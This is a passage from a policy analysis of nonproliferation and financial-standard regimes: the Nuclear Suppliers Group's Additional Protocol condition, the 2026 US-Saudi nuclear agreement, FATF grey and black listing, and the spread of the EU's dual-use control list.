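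"Pending this" implies that the buyer will adopt the protocol eventually, but the paragraph sets no deadline. Hibbs reports that Brazil and officials from many other supplier states took the text to mean that Brazil would never need a protocol. The members knew the wording was vague and accepted it to get consensus on the whole package. Only ABACC and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards system, fit the description of a regional arrangement at the time. Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states all had protocols already, so the exception was for Argentina and Brazil.

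Brazil has given many reasons for refusing. In 2010 it said it would not sign without more progress on nuclear disarmament, and a Brazilian minister called the protocol a tool of industrial espionage. The protocol would also require Brazil to give the IAEA more information about its past nuclear work. Hibbs found the strongest opposition in the defence ministry, and Brazil's navy is now building a nuclear-powered submarine whose reactor it wants to keep confidential. According to Hibbs, Argentina had no real problem with signing but held back for the sake of its relations with Brazil.

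The 2011 rule probably changed very little trade. Since 1978, members had hardly ever sold this technology to a country that did not already have it, and Hibbs thought it unlikely that anyone would sell it to Argentina or Brazil. But the rule did put the protocol into the guidelines for the first time as something a buyer should have.

### No condition for ordinary nuclear trade

Reactors and fuel make up most nuclear trade, and the club has never required the protocol for them. In 2000 it encouraged states to adopt it, and in 2005 it acknowledged that members were discussing a requirement. *Stronger International Safeguards as a Condition of Supply to Nuclear Energy Programs* (Bowen, 2021) reports that members still had no consensus by August 2021.

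If the club adopted the rule without exceptions, Argentina, Belarus and Brazil would lose access to supplies for their own reactors, and China would have to stop selling reactors to Pakistan. Non-aligned states also oppose the rule, and some of them, such as South Africa, have a vote in the club.

The club's growth may partly explain this. Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, South Africa and Türkiye all joined after it adopted the full-scope condition in 1992. Each new member brought another supplier under the guidelines but also gained a veto over any stricter rule.

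Bowen suggests that the club could exempt existing contracts, reuse the wording of paragraph 6(c), or announce a date some years ahead so that states have time to adopt the protocol. The exemption would be the easiest for China to accept but is also the riskiest, because China has already stretched the 1992 exemption to cover new reactors in Pakistan. The club could prevent a repeat by agreeing on a list of exempt contracts in advance, if China would accept one.

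Some members sell to countries without a protocol. Russia built two power reactors in Belarus and is building four in Egypt. An Argentine company worked on a research reactor in Saudi Arabia. Diplomats sometimes call the protocol a "de facto" condition of nuclear supply, which is accurate for Australian uranium and was nearly accurate for American agreements until 2026. But a country can buy a Russian or Chinese reactor without one.

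The parties to the NPT have not filled the gap. The protocol would be a new duty, unlike the full-scope condition they endorsed in 1995. In a statement to the IAEA's board, the EU (2026) pointed to a joint working paper on strengthening safeguards, presented to that year's review conference. The EU wants the IAEA and its members to "actively promote" the protocol everywhere, which is a call for persuasion that suppliers could have made in 1997.

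### How far the protocol has spread

The protocol has still spread widely. Hibbs counted 101 states with one in force in August 2010. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* lists 143 at the end of 2024, and the IAEA reported 144 in June 2025. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, so the total is at least 146, about three-quarters of all states. The share passed Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold in the mid-2000s.

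Some of these protocols are weaker than others. The total includes all five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) notes that the Chinese and Russian versions do not provide for the wider access that makes the protocol useful elsewhere. India's version is also weaker than the model protocol.

At the end of 2024, 47 states had full-scope safeguards but no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Many are small countries with no nuclear industry. The table covers the states that matter most for proliferation or nuclear trade, including three that are not among the 47 (Israel, North Korea and Pakistan).

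| State without a protocol in force | Nuclear activity | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Power reactors | Not signed |
| Belarus | Power reactors | Signed in 2005 |
| Brazil | Power reactors, enrichment, naval reactor under development | Not signed |
| Egypt | Power reactors under construction | Not signed |
| Iran | Power reactor, enrichment programme | Signed in 2003; stopped applying it in 2021 |
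| Israel | Nuclear weapons | Not signed |
| North Korea | Nuclear weapons | Not signed |
| Pakistan | Nuclear weapons, power reactors | Not signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Research reactor without fuel, plans for power reactors | Not signed |

Countries with nuclear power have adopted the protocol only somewhat more often than the rest, which suggests that suppliers' demands did not drive most of this growth. Of the 31 countries with working power reactors at the end of 2024, 26 had a protocol, or 84 per cent, against about 72 per cent of the others. The gap is partly due to the European Union, whose joint protocol took effect for fifteen states at once in April 2004 and now covers twelve of the 26.

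The timing does not support a supply explanation either. More than a hundred states had protocols before the 2011 rule existed, and adoption slowed after it. Between 2012 and 2024, 29 states brought a protocol into force for the first time (not counting Croatia and the United Kingdom, which replaced earlier ones). Only India had power reactors. The others included Vanuatu, Togo and Liechtenstein, which were not buying reactors.

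For a country like Vanuatu, the protocol means a few nearly empty forms and a very small chance of a visit from inspectors. The IAEA has campaigned since 2000 to promote the protocol and help governments conclude it, and the United States and the European Union have also pressed for it. Small states probably agreed because respectable countries had done so and they would have had to explain a refusal, which looks more like emulation than coercion.

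The supply condition probably explains a modest number of adoptions, including important ones such as the UAE's. Vietnam's may be another, since its protocol entered into force in 2012, when it was planning to buy reactors from Russia and Japan. Other important adoptions came from different bargains. Iran began applying the protocol in January 2016 under a deal with the United States and other powers that limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Trump left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, much as we would expect if it had accepted the inspections to get that relief.

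### The Saudi agreement of 2026

Saudi Arabia and the United States had discussed nuclear cooperation for more than a decade, but earlier attempts stalled because Saudi Arabia would neither accept the Additional Protocol nor give up enrichment. In July 2026 the two governments signed a 123 agreement that requires neither. According to Just Security, every other partner in a new American agreement since 2020 had signed the protocol, so this was the first use of the procedure for leaving the protocol out of an agreement.

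A separate safeguards agreement between the two countries takes the protocol's place. The IAEA would inspect at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on site, and could take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would also have to describe the buildings involved and submit a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. The IAEA's board must approve the arrangement before any joint nuclear work begins.

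Those terms resemble the protocol's, but they apply only to sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal and has studied its text, found that Saudi Arabia could mine and process uranium on its own without putting the work under the new arrangement. The text also does not appear to let inspectors visit undeclared sites. If a visit to a covered site leaves questions unresolved, the two governments need only consult the IAEA. The agreement would therefore be fairly good at catching the misuse of American equipment but would do little about a hidden programme like Iraq's.

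Enrichment depends on a two-year joint study of whether it makes commercial sense. If both governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium to 5 per cent, and after a further study to no more than 20 per cent. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state. One option is for Americans to build and run the plant so that Saudi staff never handle the centrifuges. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the study finds against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

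The Trump administration calls the separate safeguards an adequate substitute. AP's *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would make no agreement that risks proliferation. As a senator, however, he had written a bill to require the protocol and a ban on enrichment in any Saudi deal. Supporters also argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with fewer checks. That is possible, but neither has done so despite years of nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia, and both prefer to sell fuel along with their reactors. The argument is stronger for reactors, which both already sell without insisting on the protocol.

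American officials could try to fit an enrichment plant under paragraph 6(c) by claiming that the new arrangement counts as "appropriate safeguards agreements" until Saudi Arabia adopts the protocol. The club's wording for Argentina and Brazil is loose enough to invite this claim. But Saudi Arabia has shown no sign of adopting the protocol, so it is hard to see how the arrangement could be "pending" adoption. In its public assessment for Congress, the administration does not discuss how departing from the club's guidelines might affect them, but it concedes that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations".

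The agreement went to Congress in August 2026 and takes effect after 90 days of session unless Congress blocks it. On 3 December, the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicted that it would enter into force later that month. Trump has said it also depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the text contains no such condition. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and could still make the deal difficult to carry out.

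Other buyers have reason to watch the outcome. The UAE's agreement, for example, lets it ask for new terms if another country in the region gets better ones. A renegotiation might end the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium, but probably not its Additional Protocol, which is a separate agreement with the IAEA.

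## The Financial Action Task Force enforces a club standard by public listing, 2000–2026

More than 200 countries and territories have committed to applying the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), although these standards have no legal force of their own. The FATF also has no goods to withhold, whereas nuclear suppliers can refuse to sell a reactor to a state that rejects their conditions.

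The G7 countries founded the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight money laundering, which means passing criminal proceeds through banks and businesses until they look legitimate. The next year it published forty Recommendations for governments, which include making laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The FATF extended its work to combating terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001, and the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012. It is much like a supplier club in that it has no founding treaty, decides by consensus and has only 40 members, two of which are regional organisations. The members suspended Russia in 2023 and agreed in October 2026 to keep it suspended, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

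### The first blacklist

In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative countries and territories", including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. Members told their banks to take special care with customers from these places and threatened harsher measures against any that did not change. The FATF eventually reviewed 47 jurisdictions and listed 23.

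Many of the listed countries and territories changed their laws quickly. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama did enough to come off the list within a year. Russia came off in 2002 and joined the task force in 2003. Myanmar, the last country on the list, came off in October 2006.

By then the FATF had stopped adding names, because the list had caused a good deal of resentment. A small group of mostly rich states had judged outsiders by criteria the outsiders had no part in writing, and no member appeared on the list. The FATF wanted staff from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank to help assess countries against its Recommendations. Nearly every state, including those on the list, belongs to both institutions, and their boards insisted on a cooperative process that treated all countries alike. In 2002 the FATF agreed to suspend new listings while the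 three bodies tried out joint assessments, and it never resumed the old list.

The system that replaced it brought in non-members through nine regional bodies, such as GIABA in West Africa. These bodies have committed their members to the Recommendations, and the members evaluate one another. IMF and World Bank staff also lead some evaluations. In principle, all assessors use the same or similar procedures, which the FATF sets out in its *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*.

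Public listing returned after the financial crisis, when G20 leaders asked the FATF in 2009 to name high-risk jurisdictions. The G20 includes Brazil, China, India and Indonesia, so this request had broader backing than the list of 2000. Since February 2010 the FATF has published two lists. The grey list names countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to a plan to fix them. The black list names countries whose weaknesses are so serious that the FATF asks all states to apply extra checks to them or, in the worst cases, countermeasures such as banning their banks from opening branches.

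### How a country gets listed

Every country first goes through a mutual evaluation, in which officials from other governments study its laws and visit the country. They grade its laws and rules on each of the forty Recommendations, and its effectiveness on eleven outcomes, such as convicting launderers and confiscating their money.

The FATF (2022) drew up the current procedures for a new six-year round of evaluations and last amended them in June 2026. Under the version of October 2024, the FATF refers a country for special review if it meets any one of four tests:

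- a grade of "non-compliant" or "partially compliant" on 15 or more Recommendations
- either of those grades on three or more of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions
- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the eleven outcomes, with at least two of them low
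- low effectiveness on six or more outcomes

A country that joins no regional body, or won't let its evaluation be published promptly, also becomes subject to review. Staying out therefore doesn't protect a country from review, whereas a state can stay out of the Australia Group without anyone grading its controls.

The FATF prioritizes referred countries that matter most to international finance. These are its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). The FATF puts other countries in a pool and can review them later.

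A priority country then has an observation period, usually 12 months, to work through a list of required actions. At the end, a regional group of officials examines the results. If they agree that the country has fully or largely completed the actions, the review ends and the country stays off the grey list. Otherwise, they write a revised plan with deadlines, the government makes a "high-level political commitment" to carry it out, and the FATF puts the country on the list.

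One objection is enough to block a decision in a supplier club, but at FATF officials need consensus to end a country's review, so the review continues if they are divided. Once the regional group has agreed on a proposal, the full membership can change it only by consensus. A listed country with one powerful ally is therefore in a much weaker position than Pakistan was when China sold it reactors.

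To get off the list, the country reports its progress to the FATF, which meets in February, June and October. When members judge that the country has substantially completed its plan, assessors visit to check that the reforms are working and that the government still supports them. If they confirm both, the FATF removes the country from the list.

Côte d'Ivoire went through these last stages between 2024 and 2026. The FATF listed it on 25 October 2024, under the criteria of the previous round. The country's plan required better supervision of banks, reliable information on who owns companies, a stronger system for freezing assets, and a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions. On 19 June 2026 the FATF judged the plan substantially complete and approved a visit. It removed Côte d'Ivoire on 30 October, two years and five days after listing it, according to the dates in allAfrica's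 *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

### Why listing hurts

In the statement that accompanies its *grey list* (2026), the FATF asks governments and banks only to take the information about listed countries into account. It does not call for enhanced checks, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers.

Suppose a flour mill in Abidjan buys American wheat. The mill's bank has no branch in New York, so it makes the dollar payment through an account at an American bank. The American bank has to assess both the Ivorian bank and the quality of supervision in Côte d'Ivoire. After the task force lists the country, the American bank's staff may ask more questions about each payment, which adds delay and expense. The bank can raise its fees, accept the delay, or close the account. Closing it may well be easiest, because one small foreign bank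 brings in tiny fees compared with the possible penalty. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures that had let drug money through.

The market's reaction is less independent of governments than it looks. No government has imposed a sanction in this example, but the American bank is cautious largely because of what American regulators might do to it. Some governments have also attached legal duties to the lists. British law used to require enhanced checks on customers in countries on either list. Since 30 June 2026 it has required them automatically only for countries on the black list (HM Treasury, *Money Laundering Advisory Notice*, 2026), though a bank must still apply them wherever it finds a high risk.

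### What studies of the lists have found

Julia Morse, a political scientist, calls this process "unofficial market enforcement" in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021). In addition to conducting interviews, she compared countries statistically and found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard sooner than unlisted ones. The effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance, which suggests that governments were responding to financial pressure and not just avoiding embarrassment.

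This is good evidence that listing changes laws. The effect of market pressure is harder to isolate, because a listed country also gets a detailed plan, regular reviews and often foreign advice. Creating a new criminal offence is also one of the easier changes for a government to make.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated the financial damage in an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method that selects which of many economic variables to control for. On average, grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP. They estimated the components separately:

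| Type of inflow | Estimated fall, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Foreign direct investment | 3.0% |
| Portfolio investment (shares and bonds) | 2.9% |
| Other investment, chiefly bank loans and deposits | 3.6% |

An average loss of 7.6 per cent of GDP is enormous, and not every listed country will lose that much. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024 and attracted about $31 billion of foreign direct investment in 2023, a record at the time. Listing may also not cause all of the average loss, because the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and that weakness may itself drive investors away. Control variables can only partly correct for this.

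Other studies found smaller effects or none. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. It found that listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent and little sign of an effect on trade. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general penalty for listed countries in flows between banks.

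Together, the studies suggest that listing does some financial harm, that the harm varies a lot, and that the IMF paper's average is probably too high for most countries. But a finance minister has to decide before knowing the damage, so the threat of losing several per cent of GDP may be enough to get a bill through parliament even if the actual loss would have been much smaller.

### The financing of weapons proliferation

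Since 2012, Recommendation 7 has required every country to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council lists over weapons programmes in North Korea and Iran. Countries must do so "without delay", which the FATF takes to mean within hours if possible. In 2020 the FATF also began requiring governments and banks to assess the risk that someone will breach or evade these sanctions.

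If the Security Council lists a North Korean trading company, a bank in Nairobi must find and freeze any account the company holds there. This mostly requires checking names. Evasion is harder to detect, because the same people may open an account for a new company that is on no list. The bank then has to notice a shared address or director, or payments that don't fit the new company's stated business.

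These duties cover only a small part of nonproliferation. The FATF does not require banks to ask whether a customer's fermenter needs an export licence, and it does not grade countries on whether they have adopted the supplier clubs' control lists. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) contains a broader duty to control the financing of sensitive exports, but Recommendation 7 does not enforce it.

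Proliferation also has little effect on which countries get listed. Recommendation 7 is not among the six core Recommendations, so a country could fail it completely and still avoid referral if its other grades were good. But once a country is on the list, the FATF can write proliferation sanctions into its plan. Of the 18 countries and territories still on the grey list at the end of October 2026, eight had such an item outstanding in June: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Iraq, Laos, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Venezuela and Vietnam. None of the four supplier clubs has a comparable way to make a non-member fix its law.

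### Rule without a vote

About 160 of the jurisdictions that apply the Recommendations have no seat of their own at the FATF. They take part through regional bodies, but the 40 members approve the standards and the lists. China objects to the supplier clubs on the same grounds, and the objection applies more strongly to the FATF because it grades outsiders and publishes the results.

The FATF has responded by inviting more countries to its meetings. Nigeria and Jamaica joined Kenya as guests at the October meetings (FATF, 2025), and Barbados, Namibia and Thailand attended a year later. Kenya was on the grey list while it was a guest. In June 2026 the FATF also launched a Global Strategy Group, in which its president consults the chairs of the regional bodies (FATF, 2026). These changes give countries outside the FATF earlier information and a chance to argue, but no vote.

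The FATF now puts its own members on the grey list too, including Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. Still, it has not listed the biggest financial centres. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on the Recommendation about who really owns companies, but never grey-listed it. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute in London argued in the institute's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that the FATF should hold international financial centres to higher standards. A new evaluation of the United States was due to appear in December 2026.

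### Laws that don't work

The FATF takes the problem of laws that exist only on paper more seriously than the supplier clubs do, since half of its evaluation assesses whether the laws work. In 2022 it reported that countries had satisfactorily written 76 per cent of its standards into law, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but had been far less successful in putting them into practice. In October 2026 its president, Giles Thomson, said that assessors had rated effectiveness as low for 84 per cent of the outcomes they examined in the world's least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*.

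To grade effectiveness, many action plans ask for more investigations and prosecutions. A government in a hurry can raise those numbers by opening many easy cases against small offenders while serious launderers carry on.

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, gives a more independent measure of compliance. The three researchers posed as customers and sent thousands of emails to company-formation firms in more than 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner could not be traced. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, which the FATF's standard requires. Firms in tax havens followed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Several of those havens had been on the 2000 list, so outside pressure may well have produced real enforcement there, while the states that applied the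 pressure were slower to follow their own rule.

### Charities and poor countries

Under Recommendation 8, governments should protect charities from abuse by terrorists, but some have used it as an excuse to control organisations they dislike. In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law whose title referred to preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Only a handful of its 43 articles dealt with that subject. Others let the interior ministry suspend association leaders while they faced terrorism charges, which Turkish prosecutors have brought against many activists and journalists. The FATF still put Türkiye on the grey list less than a year later.

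The FATF rewrote Recommendation 8 in 2016 and again in 2023 so that it covers only organisations at real risk and calls for proportionate measures. It has also begun to criticise governments by name, urging Venezuela in June 2026 to reconsider parts of a 2024 law on non-profit organisations. That month it also added the Security Council's existing exemption for humanitarian aid to Recommendation 6, its rule on terrorism sanctions. These changes are welcome, but Venezuela's government has its own reasons for keeping the law, and banks that fear fines may still turn charities away.

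Poor countries complain instead that they have few trained investigators and that a listing may drive away foreign banks they can't easily replace. In October 2024 the FATF (2024) introduced the $10 billion threshold and made special arrangements for the least developed countries. It expected the new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. AML Intelligence reported that the FATF's president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, estimated a 47 per cent reduction in all listings.

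The protection is a little weaker than the announcement suggested. The FATF said publicly that it would give priority to a least developed country only if members agreed that the country posed a significant risk. Under the procedures, however, countries above the threshold escape review only if the officials reach consensus that the risk is not significant. A least developed country under review gets a two-year observation period unless the officials agree on a shorter one. In October 2026 the FATF also agreed to tailor its evaluations to countries with little capacity.

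### The lists in late 2026

The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026. In October, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and added none. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) confirms that the black list did not change.

| List | Countries and territories, 30 October 2026 |
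|---|---|
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |
| Black list, enhanced checks | Myanmar |
| Black list, countermeasures | Iran, North Korea |

Some countries stay on the grey list for reasons largely unrelated to their current efforts. The FATF decided in June 2014 that Syria and Yemen had completed their plans, but assessors have not been able to visit safely, so both are still listed more than twelve years later.

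Vietnam has less excuse for delay. All the deadlines in its plan expired in May 2025, and the FATF will consider further steps if Vietnam doesn't make tangible improvements by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Vietnam's exports and foreign investment have boomed in the meantime, which may be why its government hasn't hurried.

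Pressure has had the least effect on the countries on the black list. Iran agreed to a plan in 2016 and has still not completed most of it. Head Topics' *FATF Perbarui Daftar Yurisdiksi Berisiko Tinggi Tanpa Perubahan* (2026) reported that Iran had recently moved to ratify the UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, but with reservations that the FATF considers too broad. American sanctions had already cut Iran off from most foreign banks, and would still do so if the FATF took it off the list.

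## The European Union spreads control lists by law and by treaty clause, 2003–2026

Governments as far away as Panama and Singapore have chosen to copy the European Union's list of dual-use goods into their law. They did so under much less pressure than the FATF applies through the assessors, deadlines and public lists it needs to get its standard into foreign law.

The list is Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation, which the Union adopted in 2009 as Regulation 428/2009 and recast in 2021 as Regulation 2021/821. An EU regulation becomes law in every member state without a vote in any national parliament, though national authorities still decide on each licence. The annex merges the lists of all four supplier clubs with the chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025).

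Every entry has a code that shows where it came from. In 1C351, which covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, the 1 stands for special materials and the C for materials rather than equipment or software. Entries whose last three digits are in the 300s come from the Australia Group, those in the 200s from the nuclear club, those in the 100s from the missile club, and those below 100 from the Wassenaar Arrangement.

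The European Commission updates the annex about once a year, after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments then have two months to object. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists six updates between September 2021 and December 2025.

The annex binds every EU member, so the nine outside the missile club must license everything on that club's list. Cyprus, which is also outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, must apply that group's dual-use list too. Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia therefore gave up very little when they declared adherence to the missile guidelines. The Union itself belongs only to the Australia Group.

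EU law also goes further than the clubs in places. According to SIPRI, the 2021 regulation added a catch-all control on unlisted surveillance tools, which applies when the authorities tell an exporter that the tools may be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A country that copies only the regulation's annex doesn't adopt this control.

### Twenty-six copies

In *Countries having adopted the EU dual-use list as national control list* (2021), Michel and Paile of the University of Liège in Belgium tried to count the countries and territories outside the Union that used the EU list, and found 26. Twenty had lists identical to the EU's, and six added items of their own. Nineteen of the 26 belong to none of the four clubs, whereas only seven states outside all the clubs have formally declared that they will follow any club's guidelines.

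The researchers compared national laws and lists, starting with information their own unit already held. Michel and Paile-Calvo, in *Research on countries that have adopted the EU dual-use control list*, called an early version a first draft and asked readers to report missing countries because they were "almost certain" that more existed. The count is therefore probably too low. It is also five years old and doesn't cover enforcement.

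The copies vary most in how governments keep them up to date:

| Country | Match with the EU list | How it updates | Latest version found in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Exact | Automatic: the law defines the list as a translation of the EU's | Not given |
| Panama | Exact | Automatic: adopts the EU list "and its amendments" | 2019 |
| Singapore | Exact | Ministerial order | 2020 |
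| Philippines | EU list plus national items | Government decision, in practice after each EU update | 2017 |
| Jordan | Exact | Not given | 2014 |
| Moldova | Exact | Not given | 2002 |

Only Bosnia, Panama and Norway had a clear automatic link to the EU list. Eight of the 26 lists dated from 2014 or earlier, not counting those of Norway and the United Arab Emirates, where officials used the latest EU version in practice. Moldova may have copied the EU list faithfully, but it used the 2002 version, which predates controls on DNA synthesisers.

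Hopes of joining the Union explain part of the pattern. Eight of the 26 are now official candidates, and candidates have to adopt EU law. Serbia's law, for example, requires a list "in accordance with" the EU's. But hopes of membership can't explain Malaysia or Panama, and Moldova adopted its copy twenty years before it became a candidate.

Convenience probably matters more for these countries. Singapore Customs' *Updates to the Strategic Goods (Control) Order* justifies using the EU list by describing it as a combination of the four clubs' dual-use controls. A ministry that copied each club's list separately would have to track four lists updated on different schedules, remove the overlaps and create its own numbering. The EU does this work every year and publishes the result.

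### From an Australia Group meeting to Singapore's law

At a meeting in July 2022, the Australia Group added four marine toxins to its list: brevetoxins, gonyautoxins, nodularins and palytoxin. The United States published a rule on that meeting's decisions the following January in the Federal Register, titled *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023).

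The European Commission adopted updates to Annex I in February and September 2023, and one of them presumably added the toxins to EU law. On 1 August 2024 Singapore published an order that aligned its list with the 2023 EU list from 1 October, according to Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control List* (2024). Singapore government slides list the toxin entry, 1C351.d, among the changes. A Singaporean laboratory supplier that wanted to export palytoxin therefore faced a new listing 27 months after a meeting at which Singapore had no vote.

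That delay does little harm for a toxin that few people trade, but it matters more for equipment that improves quickly. The Australia Group first listed automated DNA synthesisers in 2017, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The group at first covered machines that could build DNA chains longer than 1,500 bases (the chemical units of DNA) with an error rate below 5 per cent. It has since lowered the threshold to 500 bases and dropped the condition on errors, and the new threshold became EU law on 20 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

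A German company now needs a licence to export a machine that builds chains of 1,000 bases. According to Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025), Singapore's December 2025 order follows the EU's 2024 list, so it still has the old threshold. If Singapore keeps to its usual pace, it will adopt the new threshold around the end of 2027. Until then, it can stop such a sale only through its catch-all control.

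### The non-proliferation clause

The EU has also tried to obtain promises by treaty. In November 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, its governments decided to put a non-proliferation clause into their broad agreements on trade, aid and political cooperation with outside states.

The model clause has two parts, the first much stronger than the second. In the first, both sides promise to comply fully with their existing obligations under disarmament and non-proliferation treaties. This promise is an "essential element" of the agreement, so a breach can justify suspending the whole agreement, including trade preferences and aid. In the second, the sides agree to cooperate by taking steps to join further treaties and by setting up effective national export controls, with penalties for violations. This second part is normally not an essential element, although EU negotiators may ask,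 case by case, to make it one.

The strong half of the clause therefore adds no new duty, and a state that has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't breach the clause by staying out. The half that calls for export controls carries no clear penalty. But since 2004 the Security Council has required all states to have export controls, so the EU could argue that a government with none is breaching an existing obligation.

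Most of the states that accepted the clause did so together in June 2005, when more than seventy African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and the EU revised the Cotonou Agreement on aid and trade. Under the revised agreement, a party that suspected a breach could call for consultations, which had to begin within 30 days and end within 120. If they failed, it could take "appropriate measures", with suspension as a last resort. Montenegro accepted the clause in its 2007 association agreement, and South Korea in a framework agreement of 2010. For the Cotonou countries, the clause was a small part of a package they needed for other reasons, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what they thought about export controls.

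The wording could be hard to settle, as it was with Syria. The Commission had negotiated a soft version of the clause by the end of 2003, but Britain, Germany and other members insisted on something closer to the model. Syria accepted a compromise in 2004, but the two sides never signed the agreement, more because of Lebanon and because of Syria's internal repression than because of weapons.

Canada's 2016 agreement keeps the essential element but restricts the strongest remedies. Only a "particularly serious and substantial violation" can justify ending the separate trade deal between Canada and the EU. India refused the clause outright, objecting to such political conditions during trade talks that began in 2007, although the strong half of the model clause would have bound it only to treaties it had already joined.

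The EU appears never to have invoked the clause. It has used the parallel clause on democracy and human rights many times, mainly after coups in Africa and the Pacific. One reason is that the governments most likely to breach the non-proliferation clause, such as Iran, North Korea and Syria, never had an agreement in force that contained it. The clause may still have helped European diplomats raise export controls in meetings, but there is little sign that it changed any laws.

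### Assistance and evaluation

European funding and training have probably done more than the treaty clause to spread export controls. The EU's Partner-to-Partner programme, which grew out of pilot projects in the mid-2000s, advises governments on drafting laws, issuing licences and working with exporters. Maletta and colleagues credit it and the American programme with leading roles in promoting the clubs' standards. The EU programme's managers are mostly European export control officials and academics. The programme's *Elaborating a strategic trade system of dual-use items* names the French and German licensing offices, the development agency Expertise France and three universities.

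One of the universities is Liège, whose researchers also counted the copies. This gives them unusually good access to foreign officials, but it means that some of the people measuring the copying also advise on it.

Public evaluations of the programme itself seem to be rare. It works closely with a larger EU initiative on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the European Court of Auditors reviewed in 2018. The auditors found that the initiative's objectives were too general and that it had no indicators of outcome or impact, so nobody could properly measure what it had achieved. The State Department's inspector general had found a similar weakness in the American aid in 2015.

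### Russia's veto and the lists outside the clubs

The EU can copy a club's decisions into law only when the club reaches them. Brockmann describes the three clubs that Russia can block as increasingly bogged down since 2022. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the trouble is most visible in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The clubs still agree on some changes to their control lists. The European Commission's *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024) included additions that the clubs had agreed on in 2023, some of them nuclear. The 2026 update loosened limits on industrial lasers and batteries, which the clubs had also agreed to do. Russia presumably has less reason to block a relaxation than a new control on technology it wants to buy.

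The Australia Group, where Russia has no veto, has agreed on changes to its lists most consistently. In 2024 it decided to control automated peptide synthesisers, which build the short amino-acid chains that make up some toxins. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chem/Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024) reported that the group did so because newer machines work faster and can make chains of more than 100 amino acids. The control became part of EU law in November 2025.

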